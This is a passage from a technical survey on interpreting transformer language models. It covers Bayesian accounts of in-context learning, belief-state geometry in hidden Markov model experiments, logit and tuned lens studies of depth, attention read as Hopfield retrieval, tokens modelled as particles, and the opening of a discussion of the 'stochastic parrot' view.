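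A second "autumn" raises the odds to 9 to 1 and the prediction to 0.7. This averaged prediction, called the *posterior predictive*, improves with each example even though Ann's and Ben's habits stay the same. A network with fixed weights might learn in context in this way.

We also have reason to expect training to produce such a network. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) restates the well-known result that when the training data come from many sources, the predictor with the lowest possible average loss is the posterior predictive. The proof applies to any predictor, including an enormous lookup table, so it shows what perfect training would achieve, but not whether a real transformer achieves it or by what steps.

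### In-context learning as inference about a concept

According to a survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), the first to explain in-context learning this way were Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They start from the fact that documents are coherent over long stretches. To predict the later parts of a document, a model has to infer a *latent concept*, something that shapes the whole text without appearing in it. Xie and colleagues propose that the model treats a prompt in the same way and infers the concept that its examples share:

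$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, c)\; P(c \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The examples in the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Turkey:" fit both "capital" and "largest city", so Ankara and Istanbul are both reasonable answers. If we add "Australia: Canberra", only "capital" still fits, and Ankara becomes much more probable.

Xie and colleagues built GINC, a small synthetic dataset, to test the idea. Transformers trained on it learned in context, and so did LSTMs, which lack a transformer's attention layers. The models also shared some odd behaviors with large language models. They were sensitive to the order of the examples, and they sometimes did better with no examples than with a few. The LSTMs' success suggests that the proposal is mainly about the training data and the prediction task, and that it leaves open how a transformer would carry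 out the inference.

### Any softmax can be read as a posterior

The answer may seem to lie in the attention formula, because attention weights can be read as posterior probabilities. In the two-token example from the first section, the head puts weights of 3/4 on *x* and 1/4 on *c*, which are also the probabilities of Ann and Ben after one "autumn". We can get these weights by starting with equal probabilities for two hypotheses, "*x* is the relevant token" and "*c* is the relevant token", and then updating on evidence that favors *x* by 3 to 1. The head's output, (1.5, 1), is the average of the two values under this posterior.

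But nothing in the head fixes the prior. We could equally say that the prior odds were 9 to 1 in favour of *x* and the evidence was 3 to 1 against, or that the prior odds were 3 to 1 and there was no evidence. More generally, any softmax has the form of Bayes' rule with equal priors and likelihoods proportional to the exponentiated scores. This identity follows from the architecture alone, so it doesn't show that the model performs Bayesian inference.

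A Bayesian claim about a network can be proved wrong only if researchers specify the hypotheses and their probabilities without looking at the network. They can do this by generating the text from a source they understand completely and calculating what an ideal reader would believe after each token.

### Hidden Markov models and Mess3

The usual source for such experiments is a *hidden Markov model* (HMM). It moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The probabilities of the next state and token depend only on the current state. An observer sees only the tokens, and the observer's *belief state* consists of the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

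Mess3 is a hidden Markov model (HMM) with three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability $m$ and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits a token, and the most likely token is different for each state. In this example, $m$ is 0.15, and each state emits its most likely token 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time.

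At first, the observer gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Before looking at the next token, the observer allows for the possible move, which gives (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). If that token is B, the observer multiplies by its likelihoods, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and rescales to get (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). For a general HMM, the two steps together are

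$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(z)}}{b\,T^{(z)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $b$ is the old belief and entry $(i, j)$ of $T^{(z)}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting token $z$. The denominator adds up the entries of the numerator so that the new belief sums to 1.

Three probabilities that sum to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each of the three tokens has its own rule for moving every point in the triangle, and the same three rules apply at every step. Plotting the beliefs produced by all possible sequences gives a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself.

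### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a transformer trained on Mess3 would contain this fractal, even though it was trained only on tokens. They recorded the 64 numbers in its final residual stream for every possible input. They then used a *linear probe*, an ordinary linear regression, to predict the correct belief from these numbers. When they plotted the probe's predictions, the fractal appeared.

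A regression on 64 numbers might produce a fractal by chance, so they ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the probe to 20% of the data and plotted the remaining 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe's predictions all fell near the centre of the triangle.

The picture is still weaker evidence than it looks, because in Mess3 the belief is a linear function of the next-token probabilities. A network that represented only those probabilities would pass the same test.

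Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and then starts again. The first and second bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, but an observer must know which of them is next to predict what comes later. Distances between beliefs in the network matched distances between the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), against 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The probe found the whole geometry only in the activations of all the layers together.

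Shai and colleagues note that somebody has set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear form of the representation is therefore a finding about what training produces. They also acknowledge that they did not test how their networks update a belief when a new token arrives.

### How attention approximates a recursive update

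The exact update is recursive, since each belief depends on the one before. An attention layer works on all positions in parallel, and each earlier token contributes its own vector to a weighted sum. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what a one-layer transformer could do within this limit. Their answer is to start from the belief $\pi$ that an observer would hold with no context, and add a separate correction for each token $z_s$:

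$$b_t \approx \pi + \sum_{s \le t}\big[P(S_t \mid z_s) - \pi\big],$$

where $S_t$ is the hidden state at time $t$. Each correction is what an observer would conclude from that one token alone.

In Mess3, the correction from each token shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The process stays in a state with probability $1 - 2m$ and enters it from any given other state with probability $m$, and the factor is the difference, $1 - 3m$. With $m = 0.15$ the factor is 0.55, so 5% of the correction remains after five steps. The table compares the exact belief with the sum of corrections for the process above.

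| Tokens seen | Exact belief | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) |
| A, B | (0.32, 0.51, 0.17) | (0.35, 0.53, 0.13) |
| a long run of A | (0.82, 0.09, 0.09) | (0.93, 0.04, 0.04) |

The sum is a decent approximation, but it becomes overconfident after a long run of As because it gives each one full weight, no matter how sure the observer already was.

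The formula has the same form as the output of an attention head, so matching the two term by term gives predictions about the transformer. The vector that the head's OV circuit produces for a token should point towards the corner of the triangle for the state that token makes most likely. The attention weights should depend on a token's distance, not its identity, and should shrink by a factor of $1 - 3m$ with each step back. Between the attention layer and the feed-forward module, the residual stream should contain a fractal that differs from the fractal of exact beliefs.

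Piotrowski and colleagues found all of this in trained transformers, along with a subtler effect of the softmax. At the second position, the head divides its attention between only two tokens, so the first token gets more weight than it would otherwise. The equations require the first token's vector to be shorter to compensate, and it was. The feed-forward module then warps the intermediate fractal into the correct one, separately at each position.

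When $m$ is above 1/3, $1 - 3m$ is negative. If $m = 0.4$, for example, a process now in state 1 has a probability of 0.2 of being there one step later, below the average of 1/3, and 0.36 two steps later, above the average. The correction from a token should therefore change sign at every step. A single head can't do this because attention weights can't be negative, but two heads with opposite output vectors can handle alternate steps. Transformers with one head performed worse on such processes and learned an incomplete geometry. In transformers with two heads, the heads handled alternate steps, as predicted.

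This is the clearest case of a conceptual interpretation leading to a mechanism. The idea that the network updates beliefs became a testable claim about particular attention weights and vectors. Piotrowski and colleagues noticed the decay of the attention weights first and built the theory around it, so not everything was predicted in advance. The intermediate fractal also fits less well when the states' bias towards their most likely tokens is outside a middle range, and there is no equation yet for what the feed-forward module does. Mess3 is simple enough for attention to depend on distance alone, so the same formula won't carry over unchanged to English.

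### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues studied harder tasks, which they call *Bayesian wind tunnels*, where the correct posterior has an exact formula and there are too many possible cases for a network to memorise. In one task, each sequence comes from a new random one-to-one mapping from 20 symbols to the same 20. Once the network has seen 18 pairs, two outputs remain, and a Bayesian would give each a probability of 1/2, which is one bit of uncertainty. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average.

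Another wind tunnel uses a new five-state HMM for each sequence. The sequence begins with a description of that HMM, so the network has to infer the hidden state but not which HMM generated the sequence. The researchers trained the network on 20-step sequences and tested it on longer ones.

| Transformer | Error at 20 steps | Error at 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| full model | 0.000075 bits | 0.029 bits |
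| no attention in the top two layers | 0.0016 bits | 1.79 bits |

Anyone who tested the network in the second row only at its training length would have concluded, wrongly, that it had learned to update beliefs. The precision in the first row also depends on the set-up. In a comparison of architectures, a transformer of almost the same size had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times the error in the first row. Mamba, an architecture without attention, did better, with an error of 0.024 bits.

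Agarwal and colleagues say their claim is about the function the network computes from input to output, and covers tracking states and eliminating hypotheses but not general model selection. They also propose a mechanism for the transformer, in which the first layer sets up a separate direction for each hypothesis, the middle layers eliminate hypotheses and the last layers refine the confidence. Part of their evidence is that removing any layer increases the error more than tenfold in the mapping task. But this would be true of any network that needs all its layers, so it is much weaker evidence for the proposed roles of the layers than the test with the second head is for constrained updating.

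### The martingale test

When a language model reads ordinary text, there is no known posterior to compare its predictions with. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, instead tested language models for a property that Bayesian predictions must have when the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't matter, as with repeated coin tosses.

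The property is that imagining more data should not change a prediction on average. After one "autumn", the reader in the earlier example gives the next mention a 0.625 chance of being "autumn". Suppose the reader imagines that mention before predicting the one after it. If it is "autumn", the prediction rises to 0.7, and if it is "fall", the evidence cancels out and the prediction drops to 0.5. The average is

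$$0.625 \times 0.7 + 0.375 \times 0.5 = 0.625,$$

exactly where it began. A sequence of predictions that behaves like this is a *martingale*. An equivalent statement is that, given the data so far, the next observation and any later one have the same distribution:

$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n}).$$

Falck and colleagues describe a drug trial with 100 patients in which a company has results for 50 and uses a language model to generate the rest. If the model fails the test, its forecast for a patient can depend on whether it generates that patient's result first or last, even though the order carries no information. Its forecasts can also drift as its own generated results are added to its input, a problem they call "introspective hallucinations".

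The tested models included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model continued a given dataset many times, and the researchers checked whether statistics of the continuations fell within the 95% interval of a reference Bayesian model.

| Data | Given | Continued for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin tosses | 50 | 25 | mostly inside the interval, except for GPT-4 |
| coin tosses | 50 | 100 | more frequent violations |
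| numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| symptoms and diseases, in words | 80 | 40 | violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

The violations are therefore large compared with sampling noise. The choice of prior doesn't explain them, at least for coin tosses, where two quite different priors gave intervals that differed by only about 0.0001. But falling outside an interval doesn't show how much the errors would matter in practice. Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks as the models are given more data. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the largest GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. They conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

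### Replies to the martingale test

Falck and colleagues point out that part of the failure may come from small errors that accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one mistake is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. This could explain why the longer continuations of coin tosses did worse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been trained further to follow instructions (instruction tuning), so there is less reason to expect them to predict like an ideal reader of their original training text.

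A deeper problem is that the test assumes exchangeable data, and text is not exchangeable. Even an ideal observer of Mess3 would fail it. After a single A, that observer gives the next token a 0.39 chance of being A but the hundredth token only 0.33, because the first token carries almost no information about the process's state by then. Failing the test therefore rules out a Bayesian who is certain that order doesn't matter, but not one who also considers processes with memory, as a reader of text should. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) accordingly works with a wider class of processes that includes both Markov chains and exchangeable data. Falck and colleagues could answer that a sensible Bayesian would abandon the hypothesis of memory after seeing enough random tosses, and they report similar results for different amounts of data.

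Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models respond to the order of examples when they shouldn't, and attribute this to how transformers encode position. They report that the models' predictions are still closer to Bayesian predictions than to those of a simple rule that copies the observed frequencies. After one "autumn", this rule would give "autumn" a probability of 1, while a Bayesian predictor would give it 0.625, and the two converge as data accumulate. This supports an approximate version of the Bayesian view. Being Bayesian only "in expectation" is a substantial limitation, however, because averaging over all orders removes the effect of order from any predictor, while a user gets the answer from only one order.

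*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) likewise treats trained transformers as only approximately exchangeable. It uses conditions that are weaker than the martingale property but still allow a Bayesian analysis of the transformers' uncertainty.

### Belief states in language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six ordinary language models. They gave the models strings of 20,000 letters ("F Q V F ...") generated by 40 HMMs. They had designed most of these HMMs for the study so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

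A model in this position has to infer both which process generated its input, as in the proposal by Xie and colleagues, and which state that process is in. Prediction errors fell steeply over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Balcells and colleagues suggest that by this point the model has settled on a process and is only tracking its state. Linear probes then recovered the correct beliefs with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM. For two of the four families of HMMs, the probes did better than the next-token probabilities alone would allow.

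They also intervened on the model, which the 2024 study had not done, by replacing its belief at the last ten positions with the belief that a different string would have produced. The model's predictions shifted to match the new belief, but did not shift towards it when they inserted a random belief instead. By the criteria for representation in the section on circuits, this is much better evidence than a probe provides.

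This evidence still has limits. The researchers chose HMMs that the models could already predict well. Probes also scored well even on strings in which each letter depended on at most the one before, so part of the high $R^2$ reflects something simpler than belief tracking. A belief includes the next-token probabilities, so the swaps may have worked only by changing those. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

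Strings of random letters are also very different from English, where nobody can list the hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) got closer to English by hiding a known variable in readable prose. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated feature directions. About every 20 tokens, the active direction changed to one of its neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone.

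A probe recovered the correct beliefs about the active direction from this transformer with an $R^2$ of 0.49. It also reached 0.41 on a control transformer, trained on text that used the same eight directions but jumped between them at random. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the currently active direction, and only the remaining 0.08 can reflect knowledge of how the hidden variable moves. This advantage disappeared in the part of each document before the first move, as expected, because knowing the ring does not help until then.

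## Inference as gradual refinement, memory retrieval and motion

A Bayesian observer revises a belief each time a token arrives, but a transformer also changes the vector at each position from one layer to the next, while the text stays the same. Some researchers describe this change as correcting a guess about the next token, others as recall from a memory or as the movement of tokens through a space. These descriptions are much more about how the vectors change than about what each head or neuron does.

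### Each layer as a correction to a running guess

Because the residual stream is a running sum, we can write the final logits at a position in terms of the stream $h_\ell$ after any layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logits} = \text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k > \ell} F_k\Big)\,W_U$$

Here $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist left out the sum. The result, $\text{norm}(h_\ell)W_U$, is called the *logit lens*, and it ranks the possible next tokens as if the remaining layers did nothing. In GPT-2, these rankings moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer.

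The formula is an identity, so it doesn't show that the intermediate states are guesses. The sum 10 − 9 + 2 passes through 10 and 1 on its way to 3, but 10 is not an early estimate of 3. The steady approach to the final answer is a finding about trained GPT-2 models, and it doesn't hold for all models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for several others. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top-ranked token was often the input token.

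The logit lens also systematically favours some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own in KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For comparison, a small Pythia model was only 0.0068 bits away from one with about 75 times as many parameters. Belrose and colleagues point out that this bias makes it hard to interpret the sequence of rankings as rational belief updating. Anyone who knew the bias could predict the direction of the next revision, which would violate the martingale property.

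Part of the problem is that different layers may represent the same thing differently. The *tuned lens* therefore applies a learned correction before decoding, $\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)W_U$. Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer so that the decoded prediction would match the model's final output. The correction made the decoded predictions much less biased and better at predicting text. They also found that the directions that most influenced the lens tended to have a large influence on the model.

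A trained lens can learn things that the network doesn't use. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B. After the first layer, more than 75% of the lens's top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in English text, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early choices had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the network starts with statistical guesses and refines them. But a lens trained to predict the network's output from a vector with little information will favour common tokens anyway, since that minimises its error. Gupta and colleagues report ablations of the lens that support their interpretation.

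They also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on a lens. They took the vector at the answer position while the model was judging the sentiment of a text, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D after an insertion at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after one at a late layer. The layer where the answers switched closely matched the layer where the tuned lens first put all the valid options at the top. Only the location of the switch is informative, because a vector inserted after the last layer completely determines the output, so a switch had to occur somewhere.

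### A guess and a communication channel

Someone who sees the residual stream as a guess decodes all of it into tokens, layer by layer. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, which suggests looking for a component that writes a particular direction and a later component that reads it, then removing what was written to see what stops working.

In the "Dursley" example, the previous-token head adds "preceded by D" to the stream at "urs". This information helps little in predicting the token after "urs", so a lens at that position could easily miss it, but the induction head uses it several positions later. The two descriptions are compatible because a vector with thousands of components can hold a provisional prediction, which is the only part a lens can find, along with information for other parts of the network.

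### Do later layers compute anything new?

If each layer only refines a guess, the later layers may have little left to compute. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* whether deep models use their extra layers to build on earlier results or only divide the same work into smaller steps. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions.

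They first compared the size of each layer's update with the size of the stream. The ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. If every layer added an independent vector of the same size, the stream would grow as the square root of the number of layers, so the ratio would still fall, but gradually, by about 30% between layers 40 and 80. The direction of the updates also changed near the middle. Most earlier updates partly cancelled what was already in the stream, while later ones reinforced it.

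Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what the layers after it computed, although it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. When they skipped a second-half layer only at earlier positions, it had little effect on later positions. The later layers therefore seem to adjust the current prediction largely independently of one another, without producing results that later tokens use.

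A model that solves a problem in stages within a single pass should need later layers for longer problems. To test this, Csordás and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the layer's effect on later positions. This average didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question (20 examples at each level).

They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of the 1.5B model, which has 28. The best matches were at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. They take this to suggest that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. But two models might represent the same facts about a text at similar stages and still compute them in different steps.

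The architecture does not force this pattern. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths problems did use more depth for later steps of a calculation.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extends the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. It uses three measures of the depth at which a model stops computing and starts refining. The first is the point where updates begin to reinforce the residual stream. The other two use the logit lens. One is the point where the distance between the lens's output and the final output falls below half its maximum, and the other is the point where the lens's top five tokens begin to overlap substantially with the final five. The table gives each point as a fraction of total depth for the base models on GSM8K (the two smallest are maths versions).

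| Model | Layers | Updates reinforce the stream | Distance falls by half | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the fraction of layers a model uses stays roughly stable as models grow, and doesn't increase for harder tasks or for models trained to write long chains of reasoning. But the estimate for the 14B model is 65%, 85% or 96% depending on the measure, and the values in the first column vary a good deal with model size. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, especially those based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable.

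The best evidence on the other side comes from a more controlled task. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about families, varying the number of relationships from 2 to 10. A story might say that Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, then end with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is always one token, so the model has to find it in a single forward pass.

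In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed correct answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference and performed badly throughout. Activation patching showed that models generally began combining information across tokens in earlier layers when the chain was longer. Fine-tuning on the task made the models' use of depth more adaptive, especially when the fine-tuning didn't preserve their general language ability.

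This result only partly contradicts Csordás and colleagues, who averaged over all the tokens in longer answers, which could hide an effect at one difficult token. Still, it is too strong to say that later layers never compute anything new. The claim that they only sharpen the answer also looks doubtful, because Curth and colleagues found that the last layers of almost all the models spread probability out again, perhaps to avoid overconfidence. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the middle layers of Qwen3-14B-Base may rotate or suppress existing directions before later layers realign the residual stream with the prediction.

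Protein language models show a similar pattern. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that skipping their later layers often has only a minor effect on the remaining computation. In models that don't generate proteins one item at a time, skipping some early layers also had little effect.

### Attention as retrieval from a memory

An associative memory returns a complete item when given part of it, as a few notes can bring back a song. In 1982, John Hopfield proposed a neural network that does this by repeatedly changing its state to lower a quantity called its *energy*. The stored patterns are at low points of the energy, so the state moves towards one of them.

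Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version for continuous vectors. If the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns $x_i$ and $\xi$ is the current state, then, apart from a constant,

$$E(\xi) = -\frac1\beta \log\sum_i \exp(\beta\, x_i\cdot\xi) + \frac12\|\xi\|^2, \qquad \xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi).$$

The first term lowers the energy when the state is similar to a stored pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. The number $\beta$ determines how sharply the memory distinguishes between patterns. The gradient of the energy is $\xi - X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi)$, so the update is gradient descent with a step size of 1. *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) describes the process as converging to global minima, but Ramsauer and colleagues proved only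 that the energy converges to its value at a stationary point, which may be a local minimum or a saddle point.

The update has the form of attention, with the keys as stored patterns and the query as the state. In the two-token example, the keys are (0, 1) for *c* and (1, 0) for *x*, and the query is (ln 3, 0), or about (1.10, 0). With $\beta = 1$, the update gives

$$\tfrac14(0, 1) + \tfrac34(1, 0) = (0.75,\ 0.25)$$

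and lowers the energy from −0.78 to −0.91. Doubling the first component and quadrupling the second turns this state into the head's usual output, (1.5, 1).

The equality holds for any weights, but whether the head retrieves anything in the ordinary sense depends on $\beta$ and on how different the keys are. Repeating the update in this example gives (0.62, 0.38), then (0.56, 0.44), and eventually (0.5, 0.5), so the result no longer shows which token the query resembled. With $\beta = 5$, the first update gives (0.996, 0.004), very close to a stable point at (0.993, 0.007), so the memory retrieves *x* in one step.

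Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update is enough to retrieve a pattern when the patterns are well enough separated. Similar patterns can instead share a *metastable state*, in which case retrieval returns their average. They find that in trained transformers, heads in the first layers mostly average over all the patterns, while heads in higher layers average over subsets. They also prove that the number of random patterns the memory can store grows exponentially with the dimension. But in the two settings for which they give constants, the formula guarantees storage of only about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and 11 in 75.

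A real transformer breaks several conditions of the theory. In the Hopfield version, the values are a fixed linear function of the keys, but a transformer computes values and keys separately. If two tokens had the same key but different values, no such function would exist. Each attention head also takes only one step. The next layer computes queries and keys with new matrices, so the energy landscape changes before a second step.

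The residual connection is a further problem because it adds the retrieved vector to the stream instead of replacing what was there. If we treat the query in the example as the stream, adding (0.75, 0.25) gives (1.85, 0.25) and raises the energy from −0.78 to −0.29. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't imply that a stack of transformer layers settles into a memory. Engineers can, however, build a network that does descend an energy. *A Framework for Non-Linear Attention via Modern Hopfield Networks* (2025) describes one, the Energy Transformer, which applies a single block repeatedly so that its updates follow the gradient of one energy function.

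### Tokens as moving particles

Retrieval follows one query among fixed patterns. In self-attention, though, every token is both a query and something for other tokens to retrieve, so all of them move at once. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat tokens as particles and depth as time. In their simplest model, each token $x_i$ lies on a sphere of radius 1, which stands in for layer normalisation, and moves according to

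$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\left(\frac{\sum_j e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}\,x_j}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_k}}\right).$$

The expression in brackets is attention with the query, key and value matrices all equal to the identity. $P_{x_i}$ removes the part that points along $x_i$ so that the token stays on the sphere. Each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with the most weight on those already close to it.

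Geshkovski and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the tokens all end up in the same place. Let there be $n$ tokens in at least $n$ dimensions, starting at random points spread uniformly over the sphere, with $\beta > 0$. Then, with probability 1, there is a point $x^*$ and positive constants $C$ and $\lambda$ such that

$$\|x_i(t) - x^*\| \le Ce^{-\lambda t} \quad \text{for every token } i.$$

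The result also holds for other query and key matrices if they stay the same at every depth and the value matrix is the identity. This is because, in that many dimensions, the randomly placed tokens all lie in one half of the sphere, and the token nearest the edge of that half always moves inwards.

The collapse can take a very long time. If two tokens start at right angles, like the keys in the two-token example, the angle between them initially shrinks at 31 degrees per unit of time when $\beta = 1$, but at only 0.005 degrees when $\beta = 10$, because each token then gives nearly all its attention to itself. In simulations with more tokens, Geshkovski and colleagues saw a few clusters form quickly and then merge slowly, but they couldn't yet explain these long-lived clusters. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) has since developed a theory in which such clusters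 precede the final collapse, and shows that the choice of normalisation changes how fast tokens draw together.

The evidence from a trained model is suggestive but limited. Geshkovski and colleagues gave ALBERT XLarge v2 a paragraph from Wikipedia and measured the similarity between every pair of tokens at different layers. The number of nearly identical pairs grew up to the 24th and last layer, and running the model for 48 layers strengthened the effect. But this was a single prompt, and ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, much as the theorem assumes, while GPT-3 has different weights in each of its 96 layers. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues showed in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) that even with constant weights, the value matrix affects the shape that tokens approach.

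The theorem also leaves out the feed-forward modules, which change each token separately and could push tokens apart. Geshkovski and colleagues consider the analysis of the full system an open problem. The theorem describes what happens as time goes to infinity, but a transformer has a finite number of layers. A language model that reached that limit would be useless because its vectors, and therefore its predictions, would be the same at every position.

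The model has no causal mask either. With one, the first token would attend only to itself and never move, while the others could still move towards it. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a real model, Pythia-410m. About 0.4% of its token vectors hardly changed direction in the middle layers, and those they checked were the first tokens of documents. The mask may not fully explain this, because the feed-forward modules could still have moved these tokens.

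For the other 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers turned the vectors by similar small angles, and deeper Pythia models took smaller steps. Both results would be expected if the layers were approximating smooth motion. But consecutive steps on a smooth path should also point in similar directions, and Liu and colleagues found only weak correlations between them.

Liu and colleagues suggest that most layers instead make similar corrections with different errors, which partly cancel out. The expected squared error of an average of $\ell$ independent estimates falls as $1/\ell$. When they fitted the losses of about 200 language models, the part that depended on depth fell as $1/\ell^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 1.2 \pm 0.3$. This matches the prediction but isn't conclusive, because small networks learning smooth dynamics also gave an exponent near 1 before they had finished training. They don't claim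 that one description covers every layer, and the first and last layers turned vectors by nearly a right angle.

### Layers as reshaping distributions

An informal proposal from an online forum applies the idea of motion to whole sets of inputs. In a network that labels pictures as cats or dogs, all possible cat pictures form one region of the input space and all dog pictures another. Each layer stretches, rotates and shifts the space, and its nonlinear step then folds or squashes part of it. After enough layers, the two regions are easy to separate. On this view, a vector's position carries its meaning, and a direction such as "more cat-like" may apply only in part of the space.

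The geometry is correct for a simple feed-forward network. A step that sets negative numbers to zero sends both (−1, 2) and (−3, 2) to (0, 2), so it squashes part of the space. But the proposal includes no experiments, and its author had not yet worked out how it applies to transformers. In a transformer, the residual connection adds the original vector back, which can undo the squashing, and attention makes the change to one token depend on the others.

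The claim about position is at least testable, because if directions have only local meaning, adding the same direction to vectors in different parts of the space should have unrelated effects. In the word swaps in Claude's activations, described in the section on circuits, the same direction often had the expected effect on very different questions, which is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim. But the swaps worked less well for number words than for countries, so directions may have a general meaning for some concepts and only a local one for others.

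## Readings of the whole system: predictor, simulator, understander

Some interpretations describe a transformer's vectors as particles, memories or corrections to a guess. In public arguments about language models, people more often describe the whole system, saying that it parrots its training text, plays a character or understands what it reads. These readings are vague about the inside of the network, but most imply something about it, so evidence from inside it could count against them.

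### The stochastic parrot

Emily Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper on the dangers of very large language models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite that paper for what they call the deflationary view, which they reject. They describe it as the view that a language model has no grasp of concepts, facts or principles, and predicts well only because it has picked up superficial patterns in how words occur together. On this view, the model is essentially a huge *n-gram model*, which counts how often each word follows each sequence of $n-1$ words. After "The best pet is a", an n-gram model would compare how often "dog" and "cat" came next in its training text.

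A pure table of counts could not do what current models do. With GPT-3's vocabulary there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible sequences of five tokens, so almost any longer prompt is new and the table would have no entry for it. Defenders of the view therefore need something more flexible, such as a large collection of rules of thumb based on shallow correlations. They are still committed to the claim that the network's internal states track words and which words occur together, not the things the words describe. A network that kept an internal record of something absent from its training text, and used that record to predict, would be evidence against this claim.

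Another possible view is that words can't have meaning for a system whose only contact with the world is text, however elaborate its processing. This is a claim about what meaning is, so finding a particular circuit in the model couldn't refute it.

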